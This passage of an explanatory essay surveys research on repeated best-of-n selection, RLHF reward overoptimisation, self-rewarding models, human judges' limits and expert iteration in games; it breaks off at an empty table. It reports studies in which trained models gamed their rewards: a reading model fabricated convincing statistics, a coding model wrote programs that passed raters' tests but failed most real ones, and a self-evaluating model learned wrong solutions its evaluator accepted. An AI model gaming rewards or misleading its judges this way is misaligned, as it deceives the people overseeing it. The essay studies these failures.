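In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new proxy on the labels, then used it to train the language model for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They measured progress on 2,000 other instructions and ran almost every set-up with eight random seeds.

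Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences when training restarted from the original model each round. The gold score achievable at a given KL divergence rose by a smaller amount each round, and for most methods the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried.

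Average scores also showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. The mismatch shrank at first, while the model's answers came to resemble that round's training data, then grew as training continued. This happened in all four rounds, though fastest in the first. The mismatch matters for best-of-n because it selects answers from the top of the distribution.

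The researchers varied what each round inherited from earlier ones.

| Inherited from earlier rounds | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only; average of all scores; lowest score; average of the models' weights | Little difference with small proxies; using the average or lowest score improved most with the larger ones |
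| Language model | Restart from the original; continue from the last round; start from a blend of the two | Restarting was the most reliable |

Pooling gave the reward model more data as well as fresher data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first. Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from quantity. Freshness seems to help too, because the version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Separating the two effects would take another run with 4,000 comparisons, all from the starting model.

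The result about starting points counts more against the optimistic case. Continuing each round from the last round's model, the option closest to the hypothetical, did worst. That model overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. A model that restarted from the original each time, with preference data combined in the same way, improved in every round. But restarting keeps only the better reward model and discards the earlier rounds' improvement in the model itself, which repeated selection is supposed to build on.

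The blended starting point was an average of the weights of the previous round's starting and finished models. It gave steady progress, particularly with the larger proxy, but did not catch up with restarting, and runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might catch up with more rounds.

The advice about data probably carries over to best-of-n, since it concerns what the reward model learns, not how engineers use its scores. The figure of 200 nats does not carry over, because ten rounds of best-of-10 with exact copying add up to only about 22 nats, and reinforcement learning typically uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

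Continued training may also have failed partly because its steps were too large. Each round pushed the model well past the point where the gold score peaked before any new labels were collected. One round of best-of-10 moves the model 1.4 nats, so new preferences could be collected long before the gold score starts to fall. However, Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to loss of variety over prolonged training, and fine-tuning on winners also reduces variety.

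Best-of-n allows a compromise that they did not test. Engineers could restart from the base model's weights each round but train on winning answers from the latest model. Restarting would discard accidental damage to the weights, while the training data would preserve the progress, along with any bad habits in the winning answers.

The reward model might never stabilise, even with unlimited rounds of retraining. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if optimising a language model against it and then retraining it on the results would leave it unchanged. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining produces a stable reward model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the language model's answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't meet that condition, and best-of-n may not either, because a tiny change in two scores can change which answer is selected.

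### How developers have run the loop

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and language models roughly weekly with new human preferences. Their reward models had been unreliable at high scores, where there was little training data. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai's team restarted from the same initial model in every round, which later proved the safest option.

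Meta's Llama 2-Chat is closer to repeated best-of-n, because it relied on selection alone until its fourth version. Meta kept collecting preferences on the latest version's answers and retraining its reward models.

Meta trained its third version only on winners that the second version had written. The model improved overall but got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems, so a rising average can hide the loss of a particular skill. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this largely solved the problem. But old winners can also limit the model's improvement if they are much worse than what it now writes, for the same reason that reference data limited the gain in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem.

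Neither project shows how far such a loop can go. Both stopped after a modest number of rounds, and both changed other things along the way, including the amount of human data. They also relied on a steady supply of human labels. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about whether a model can do without them by judging its own answers.

### When the model is its own judge

A model can only improve by this route if it is better at checking answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. If J is the average true quality of a set of answers, then

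gap = J(answers after filtering by the judge's scores) − J(all answers).

The gap is the gain from selection before any training, so the breeder's equation predicts it under the bell-curve assumptions. In each round, the model improves by at least the gap minus whatever training fails to transfer.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, an open model from 2024, answered 53.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed the model's own step-by-step check, accuracy rose to 57.2%. The same filter did not change the accuracy of the half-billion-parameter version. Requiring answers to pass several different kinds of check usually increased the gain somewhat, because the checks tended to make different mistakes.

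When Song and colleagues trained the Qwen1.5 models on the answers that passed and repeated the process, the gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, or within four on harder mathematics. It shrank about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. Part of the first round's improvement in the two smaller models came only from learning to write the final answer in the required format.

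Meanwhile, the models' answers became less varied. The models solved more problems with a few attempts but fewer with many, probably because they rejected rare correct answers and grew more confident in common wrong ones. Two further tests with the 7-billion-parameter model support this explanation. The number of problems it solved with many attempts did not fall over the rounds when the researchers filtered answers with the exact solutions, but it still fell when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. A stronger judge therefore doesn't prevent the decline if it keeps approving the same wrong answers.

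Song and colleagues also varied the judge and the writer separately. The gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank as the writer got better, since a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot. A reward model that stays the same while the writer improves will therefore have more trouble spotting mistakes, even if all the outputs it scores are in a familiar style.

Some tasks offer little to select on. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model tested, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised one large model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku is much simpler than solving one. An essay on tides involves both kinds of task, so a model might notice that its explanation is muddled but miss a wrong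 date.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a poor starting model can make any single round of self-training fail, but that the starting model's influence fades exponentially over repeated rounds. These theorems are about whether a model becomes consistent, not whether it becomes right, because the analysis defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it.

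Under their update rule, each ideal round raises every answer's probability to a fixed power greater than 1 and then rescales, which has exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose the power is 2, and a model gives one answer a probability of 40% and two others 30% each. Over three rounds, the favourite's probability rises to 47%, then 61%, then 83%, whether or not it is correct. Self-training of this kind therefore has the same strengths and limits as the low temperature used with the chess models.

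### Why chosen and rejected answers grow alike

Most self-rewarding systems judge answers using a more informative signal than raw probability. The model writes several answers, scores them against a written guide, and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

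Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers fades over the rounds, because the model's worst answers improve as the model does. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the difference between the two in scores from a separate judge shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them became more similar. The researchers attribute this to the loss of variety that preference training causes.

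Wang and colleagues also show why DPO stops learning when the chosen and rejected answers have nearly identical internal representations. Each training step depends on the difference between two gradients, which are the directions in which to adjust the model to make each answer more likely. They prove that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. When the representations are nearly identical, the gradients are too, so they nearly cancel.

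To fix this, they take rejected answers from the original model whenever those score lower than the current model's worst. The next table shows how often each version of the Llama model beat GPT-4 Preview, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also includes the simplest method, fine-tuning only on the answers the model rates highest.

| Round | Fine-tuning on top-rated answers | Contrast with current worst answers | Contrast with original model's worst answers |
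|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 15.7% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 17.1% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 19.7% | 29.1% |

In the first column of results, which is the closest of the three to repeated best-of-n, performance rose slightly for two rounds and then fell below where it started. The changes are small enough to be partly noise, but the model also ended below its starting point on the two other benchmarks. Fine-tuning on winners uses no rejected answers, so its updates don't cancel out when the candidates become alike. The model keeps changing as it trains on winners that are hardly better than its average answer, but it doesn't improve.

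The other columns show that a loop can keep gaining for at least four rounds when it learns from contrast, and that preserving the contrast helps a lot. Wang and colleagues' full method, which also improves the chosen answers by having a temporary next version of the model write them, reached 29.4% in two rounds with about the same computation. The benefit was much smaller for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which reached 32.9% with the standard method and 33.7% with theirs. Answers also grew longer, though the gains remained when the benchmark corrected for length. The experiment doesn't test for superhuman quality, because another model judged all the answers and even the best result lost most comparisons with GPT-4 Preview.

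Replacing the Llama model's own scores with those of a specialised 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference, but a 13-billion-parameter one improved the results of both contrast methods.

When nothing outside the model corrects the judge, long training can make the model's outputs worse even as its reward rises. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model received a reward when an evaluator answered "Yes" to questions about its solutions, such as whether they were correct. Accuracy rose at first. When training continued well past the point where accuracy levelled off, with the model as its own evaluator, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted.

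Giving the evaluator the true answer to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, which is encouraging when only a few reliable labels are available per round. Stopping early also avoided the collapse but, as the paper notes, left the evaluator as easy to exploit as before. For essays, which have no answer key, careful human judgements on a small share of prompts might also prevent the collapse, but the experiment didn't test this because its problems had definite answers.

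The same failure appears in creative writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained directly on its own checks of its stories, began to insert stray non-English tokens into the text. In one story, meaningless symbols interrupted a sentence about a reporter who covered small-town oddities. A measure of repeated phrases also rose from 11.5 to 13.6. The paper's own method, which compares stories in pairs and uses a training curriculum, lowered it to 7.5. Even occasional human checks would have caught the stray symbols, since any reader would notice them.

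### What keeping the best version protects

One safeguard is to save every version of the model and return to the best one if later rounds make it worse. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much this helps. In the study, four AI agents tried to improve a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on six benchmarks in programming, science, mathematics and using a computer terminal. In each attempt, an agent designed training data, trained a copy of the model on it, saw the resulting score and decided what to try next. There was no reward model, and every attempt started from the same base model, so gains could not compound as they might in repeated selection.

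A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. In 23 runs, the agent continued after reaching its best score; 18 of those ended below that best and five matched it. The 18 lower finishes are less bad than they seem, because a run that continues past its best score can't end above it. The more informative result is that only one of the 24 runs ended on a new best, whereas chance would put the best attempt last about a fifth of the time in a typical run of four or five attempts. This doesn't show that feedback was useless, because agents may also have tended to stop when further attempts weren't helping.

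An agent could keep its best version, so these later failures didn't have to affect the model it submitted. But choosing among versions is itself a form of best-of-n, and it has the same weakness when the scores are unreliable. One agent's best version scored 64% on a set of hard science questions during the search but 52% when Meng and colleagues re-evaluated it, below the untrained base model's 61%. Other versions did better the second time, and the two scores differed by 3.9 points on average across the 12 runs compared. In 4 of the 24 runs, the submitted model scored below the base model in the final evaluation.

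The choice of evaluation matters even more in repeated best-of-n, because if engineers compare versions by the reward model's own scores, the latest will usually look best even when overoptimisation has made it worse. They need fresh human judgements, or at least a reward model that wasn't used in the selection. A broad average isn't enough either, as Meta's rhyming poems show.

Returning to an earlier version also doesn't remove whatever caused the decline. The restored model still has the same narrow range of answers, and if the reward model hasn't changed, the next round will probably go wrong in the same way. On one benchmark, the RSIBench-Data agents spent between $24 and $97 per run after reaching their best score, without improving on it.

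The safeguard works only if the original model is among the versions compared. In a separate trial, Meng and colleagues had an agent based on the model Kimi K2.6 design training data for Kimi K2.6 itself. The first version it evaluated solved 8% of a set of programming tasks, and later ones reached 21%. The agent finally selected a version that scored 22%, which it had trained for a single step on one very short example, leaving the model almost unchanged. The untouched model scored 33%, so on these scores the best choice was not to train at all. Some of the difference may be noise or an effect of the set-up, since such a slight change to the model should hardly affect its score.

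## Can a judge recognise work better than any human has produced?

Fresh human labels can correct a reward model only if the judges supplying them can tell which answer is better. They usually can early in the loop, but this is less certain once the model writes about as well as the best human, because the judges then have to rank work that none of them could have produced.

Meta's researchers were optimistic about this in their Llama 2 paper. They argued that a model fine-tuned on answers written by people can be no better than the most skilled of those people, and that it also learns from their worst examples. In their view, comparisons avoid that limit because the model may write answers during training that even the best annotators would not have thought of, and people can still say which of two such answers is better. They compared this to art, which many people can appreciate and criticise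 without being accomplished artists.

They also credit this process with the superior writing of language models, but their evidence is weaker. Scores rose over successive versions of the model as the worst answers disappeared, but removing bad answers raises the average without improving the best ones. When they say models have surpassed people, they mean annotators on certain tasks, a much lower standard than the best human work.

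Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, bases a research programme on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a large code base written by a model. People are poor at finding subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily check whether it is real. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike extends the idea to a chain of assistants. An assistant that helps with evaluation has an easier task than the model that wrote the answer, so its work is easier for people to evaluate. He expects people's evaluations to train a more capable model than their demonstrations could.

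In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. A website has a clear standard of success, which an essay lacks.

### Ranking two nearby answers

In repeated selection, the judge also compares only the current model's answers, so it never has to imagine the final output. Similarly, an optician finds a patient's prescription by repeatedly asking which of two lenses looks clearer, even though the patient could not have named the prescription or made the lenses.

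Repeated best-of-n selection works as long as the judge ranks the current candidates better than chance. The judge's ceiling is the quality at which it no longer does so, and selection can surpass the best human work only if that ceiling is higher than the quality of that work.

In the earlier example, the best answer from 1,000 people was 3.24 standard deviations above the model's starting average. Suppose the spread recovers after every round, and the judge's accuracy starts at 0.7 and falls linearly to zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is at 4 standard deviations, the model's average passes the best human answer in the sixth round of best-of-10. If the ceiling is at 3, it never does, because the average can only approach 3.

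Accuracy could also fall below zero. Judges would then tend to prefer the worse answer, and further selection would make the model worse.

### Flaws that buyers do not notice

John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, rejects the idea that checking work is generally easy. If he researched something in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he expects he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He did not notice them when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no incentive to fix them. He thinks that Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, regards such cases as exceptions, and that this difference explains most of their disagreement about AI.

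Wentworth gives more examples in the comments. If a contractor sends him a large piece of code, stating precisely what it should do may take as much work as writing the code. If he reads a paper about how a protein affects inflammation after surgery, he can look for signs of made-up data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right.

One commenter replies that a buyer only needs a product that improves their life, even if a better one is possible, and that people gain enormously from relying on work they could not do themselves. This argument is stronger for buying a refrigerator than for repeated selection, which keeps optimising for whatever the judge notices.

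Suppose an essay's quality has a visible part, such as how lively it is, and a hidden part, such as whether its facts are right. If the two are unrelated, selection improves the visible part and leaves the hidden part unchanged. But livelier essays may be less accurate. If the correlation is −0.3, each round of best-of-10 from a bell curve raises the visible part by 1.54 standard deviations on average and lowers the hidden part by 0.46. Overall quality still rises unless the hidden part matters more than 3.3 times as much as the visible part. Correctness could easily matter that much in a mathematical proof, because one mistake can make the rest worthless.

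In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. In practice, a judge can reject any program that is too hard to follow and ask for a simpler one. The same rule would keep many hidden mistakes out of essays and theories. But it would also reject work that is good in ways the judge can't follow, which may include some work better than any human has produced.

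### Random and systematic mistakes

Some human mistakes do little harm because they average out. If people pick the better of two answers 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 people will pick it 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 people will pick it 98% of the time. A reward model trained on many such choices can likewise be more accurate than any of the people who made them. But if a shared misconception leads people to pick the better answer only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 people will pick it 2% of the time.

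In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with ten by chance alone, yet the best network recognised 91% of the test digits. Networks needed more correctly labelled images as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

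Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The networks still did well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. They did worse when the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one.

A character in *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, cites this kind of evidence as a reason for optimism. She asks why biased human ratings should do more than slightly reduce an AI's performance.

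Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the opposing case in a list of reasons why he thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that predicts their ratings perfectly must also predict the errors, and will give higher scores to whatever causes them. He concludes that perfectly maximising such ratings would be fatal. Whether or not he is right about that, fitting human labels more closely cannot remove an error that the labels share.

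In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre and Wentworth discuss Yudkowsky's claim. Tyre describes a kind of adverse selection, in which training discourages the misleading answers that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss. Wentworth says that small errors in a reward model are safe if it is approximately right everywhere, but that human ratings are sometimes very far from what people want. Tyre isn't convinced that small errors are harmless, and gives the example of trying to maximise the number of pages he read each day, which led him to read lighter books.

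The evidence on label noise and Yudkowsky's argument are compatible because they apply to different situations. Rolnick and colleagues' networks succeeded when the correct label was the most common one, but Yudkowsky is concerned with cases where most raters make the same mistake. The networks were also tested on ordinary images rather than images chosen to fool them, whereas selecting for high ratings picks out answers that raters overrate.

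### When judges prefer confident answers

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a hard question are right, and all of those are hesitant because the evidence is mixed. Another 50% are hesitant and wrong, and the remaining 10% are confident and wrong. Raters can tell right from wrong when both answers are hesitant, but they always prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. If they see one right answer and one wrong one, they choose the right one about 83% of the time.

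A second group of raters is also right 83% of the time, but its mistakes are random. With enough labels from this group, a reward model learns to rank every right answer above every wrong one. A reward model trained on the first group's labels learns to rank the confident wrong answers highest. The next table shows the effect of repeated best-of-2 with exact copying. The last column shows how often the first group would choose correctly between a right and a wrong answer from the current model.

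| Round | Right answers, random mistakes | Right answers, preference for confidence | Accuracy of raters who prefer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 83% |
| 1 | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| 2 | 87% | 59% | 15% |
| 3 | 98% | 43% | 1% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 19% | nearly 0% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 3% | nearly 0% |

Selection by the biased raters helps for two rounds and then erases the gain. New labels from the same raters would not help, because the raters still prefer confidence and now see confident wrong answers more often. The problem would not show up in their ratings either, because the answers match their preferences better every round.

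The example is harsh because it contains no confident right answers. If one answer in 100 were confident and right, replacing a hesitant right one, and raters ranked such answers highest, the share of right answers would fall to about 30% before recovering, and would pass 99% after nine rounds. A shared bias is therefore most damaging when the model rarely or never produces good answers that appeal to the raters.

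### Training against time-limited raters

In experiments, human judges became less accurate as a model trained on a flawed reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports results on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a coding model of similar size wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

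Wen and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning on rewards that imitated human judgements. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

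For 250 questions per task, the raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
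| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. This may be partly because the scoring counted a rater who was exactly 50% confident as rejecting the answer. But the rise in wrong answers that raters approved doesn't depend on such cases, and it was large for every reward.

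After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests that raters tended to write. One such program passed every test the raters tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

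Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the reward, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. Laziness does not explain it either, because on the programming task raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

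The study used reinforcement learning on small models, and raters judged answers one at a time instead of comparing them. Best-of-n changes a model less in each round, so it might take longer to find the same weaknesses. But the tasks were well within human ability, which is more worrying for repeated selection. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. A hurried judge can therefore fail to recognise work as good as careful people already produce, let alone work better than the best human output.

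### Improving the training data instead

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) describes a way to get better results from unreliable judges. In most of the experiments, a small language model simulated a fallible human, both writing example answers to train a larger model and comparing pairs of answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, and the models had from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters.

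After fine-tuning on the flawed examples, the larger model was better than its supervisor but much worse than it would have been after fine-tuning on correct answers. Ye and colleagues then tried to improve it with several rounds of DPO, using the small model's comparisons. This helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse.

In tests on school mathematics, DPO worked when the comparisons were always right. When they were unreliable, it needed a strong penalty on KL divergence from the starting model to prevent overoptimisation, but that penalty also kept the model from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes in its examples.

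Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the examples:

1. Engineers split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Each model answers the prompts from the half it has not seen, so it can't just repeat the existing answers.
3. The judge compares each new answer with the existing one. If the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one, with at most 15% of the examples changing per round.
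4. Engineers train a new model on the updated examples, starting again from the original pretrained model.

This is close to repeated best-of-2. It also resembles the compromise Wolf and colleagues did not test, in which each round restarts from the base model but trains on the latest winners.

Over six rounds, refinement did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. The differences were modest, because within each combination the scores of both methods fell within a range of roughly four to eight percentage points. Replacing examples without using the judge made the model worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful. Ye and colleagues note that the examples improve on average as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time.

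The paper also reports a study in which people had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. Refinement improved the model over two rounds. DPO with a weak penalty improved the model quickly at first but then levelled off, while DPO with a strong penalty improved it slowly. These results most resembled the simulations in which the examples were unreliable but the comparisons were reliable.

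One example supports Meta's claim that people judge better than they write. A worker asked to explain a "random forest" described an unmapped natural forest, while the model correctly explained it as a machine-learning method. The judge chose the model's answer.

In the second round, however, people chose the model's answers less often. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers may have become too complex for hurried workers to evaluate, or that the model may not have been producing consistently better ones. If the first explanation is right, the judges were nearing the limit of what they could evaluate.

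The cap on replacements also keeps selection mild. Six rounds at 15% make at most 0.9 replacements per example, which is less than one full round of best-of-2. The results show that weak judges can improve a model in small steps, but the experiment involved too little selection to show whether shared mistakes would eventually dominate.

### Raising the judge's ceiling

Checkable outcomes help a judge most, because whether a program runs or a proof passes a formal check doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The check still has to be thorough. Wen and colleagues based their programming reward on running real tests, but they used two simple ones that wrong programs could easily pass.

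The correct answers to the reading questions suggest that more time also helps judges, but careful labels may not be enough. One of the reward models for those questions learned from people who judged without a time limit, yet training on it produced the largest rise in rater error.

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, each judge's individual error also has a standard deviation of 1, and their shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5. One judge then has an accuracy, measured as the correlation between score and true quality, of 0.67. Ten judges reach 0.86, and no panel can exceed 0.89. For work that none of the judges fully understands, the shared error might have a standard deviation of 2, in which case using ten judges instead of one would raise accuracy only from 0.41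 to 0.44.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right panel depends on what its judgements are for. If they are evidence about a difficult matter of fact, developers should choose people for their expertise, and following the majority can be reasonable. If they are evidence about what a community believes or prefers, the panel should represent that community, and disagreement is part of what developers want to measure. For an essay on tides, physicists are better judges of whether the explanation is correct, while ordinary readers are better judges of whether they enjoy it.

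Model-written critiques apply Leike's principle. In work he describes from his time at OpenAI, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and researchers trained a critic model to point them out. The critic missed far fewer bugs than the ChatGPT baseline. Leike estimates that the improvement was roughly equivalent to using 30 times as much pretraining compute, although the test bugs were of the same kind as those in training.

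It was less clear whether the critic helped human judges. When judges tried to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them, those with the critic's help were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike calls the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and expects a stronger model to have a clearer effect. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence of how much the best current models would help.

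Another approach trains the model to write answers that are easier to check. In the experiment Leike describes, researchers trained one model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a small verifier would accept, and a second to write wrong solutions that it would accept. They trained the verifier to tell the two apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When researchers trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell.

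The model solved fewer problems than it could have because its solutions had to be easy to check. Leike thinks the mistake was making it do all its reasoning in a form that the small verifier could follow. He suggests letting it reason freely first and then write a clear solution, though his team had not tried this.

Looking inside the model has also had mixed results. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe detected flaws almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the misleading programs from Wen and colleagues' own model.

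A reward model might also generalise beyond the people who trained it. Leike reports experiments that trained a large model on a much smaller model's imperfect labels. The larger model often became considerably more accurate than its supervisor on ordinary language tasks, but only slightly more accurate on reward modelling, which matters most here. Leike considers this some evidence that relying on unaided human feedback will eventually stop working, though he notes that people differ from small models.

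Developers can measure a judge's accuracy on work above the human best even if nobody can score that work directly. Leike suggests deliberately adding a flaw to a model's answer. The altered version is very probably worse, so developers can check how often judges prefer the original. If the model's essays on tides improved each round but judges became less able to spot an inserted error, this would warn developers that the ceiling was near. The test works only if the inserted flaws resemble the mistakes the model makes. It also shows only whether judges recognise damage, and they might do that well but still fail to recognise an idea better than any they have seen.

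## Where has selection produced better work than the best humans?

Board games are the clearest case of repeated selection surpassing the best humans, because the rules determine the winner and nobody has to judge quality. AI has also beaten skilled people or their best published results in mathematics, persuasion and creative writing. But only some of those wins came from selection, and fewer still came from repeated rounds of selecting outputs and training the model on them.

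### Games: turning search into training targets

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe expert iteration, which pairs a fast player with a slow one. The fast player, the apprentice, is a neural network that suggests moves at a glance. The slow player, the expert, explores thousands of possible continuations before it moves. Each round has four steps:

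1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and works out which moves are strongest.
3. Engineers train a new apprentice to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

Search corresponds to best-of-n here, and training the apprentice corresponds to distillation. Anthony and colleagues identify two factors that determine how fast the apprentice improves: how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, and how much of that lead the next apprentice learns. In repeated best-of-n, these correspond to the gain from selection and the share of that gain that training transfers to the model.

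The experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The first apprentice learned by copying a plain search with 10,000 simulated games per move. It became about as strong as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the apprentice guided the search, the two together won 97% of games against the plain search. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56% against the original.

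The apprentice also played better when it learned how often the search had explored each move, rather than only which move the search chose. The two versions predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one that learned from the exploration counts was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. Its training penalised it less for confusing two moves of similar strength. Fine-tuning only on the winners of best-of-n, like learning only the chosen move, discards information about how close the other candidates came.

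The apprentice improved in each of three rounds of 243,000 moves, and a version with smaller, more frequent updates did better. In a longer run, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts that did search. The hypothetical depends on this kind of compounding, in which a quick attempt becomes better than anything a long search had previously found. The final program, with search, won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. Anthony and colleagues did not test it against people.

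### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go and used about 100,000 times more computation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and learned from no human games.

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability to every move and estimates who will win. During training, a search runs 1,600 simulations, favouring moves that the network rates as probable or that have worked well in earlier simulations. How often the search visits a move determines that move's new probability. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds that A loses and spends 70% of its visits on B. Training then pushes the network towards giving B 70%, and the next search from a similar position starts with B as the favourite.

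Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of that result, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The first term teaches the network to judge positions, and the second teaches it to copy the search. The network therefore serves as both writer and judge, but the judge keeps learning from results that the rules decide.

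Silver and colleagues also guarded against losing variety and accepting a worse network. They mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so the search could try any legal move. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best one and had to win more than 55% of them to replace it. An equally strong network would pass by luck only about 2% of the time.

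One AlphaGo Zero run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, or about 196 rounds of 25,000 games each. A second, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the improvement in each round as small.

The next table gives the ratings from a tournament held after the 40-day run. Every program had five seconds per move. A program rated 200 points above another wins about 75% of their games.

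| Player | Elo rating | Record against people |
|---|---|---|
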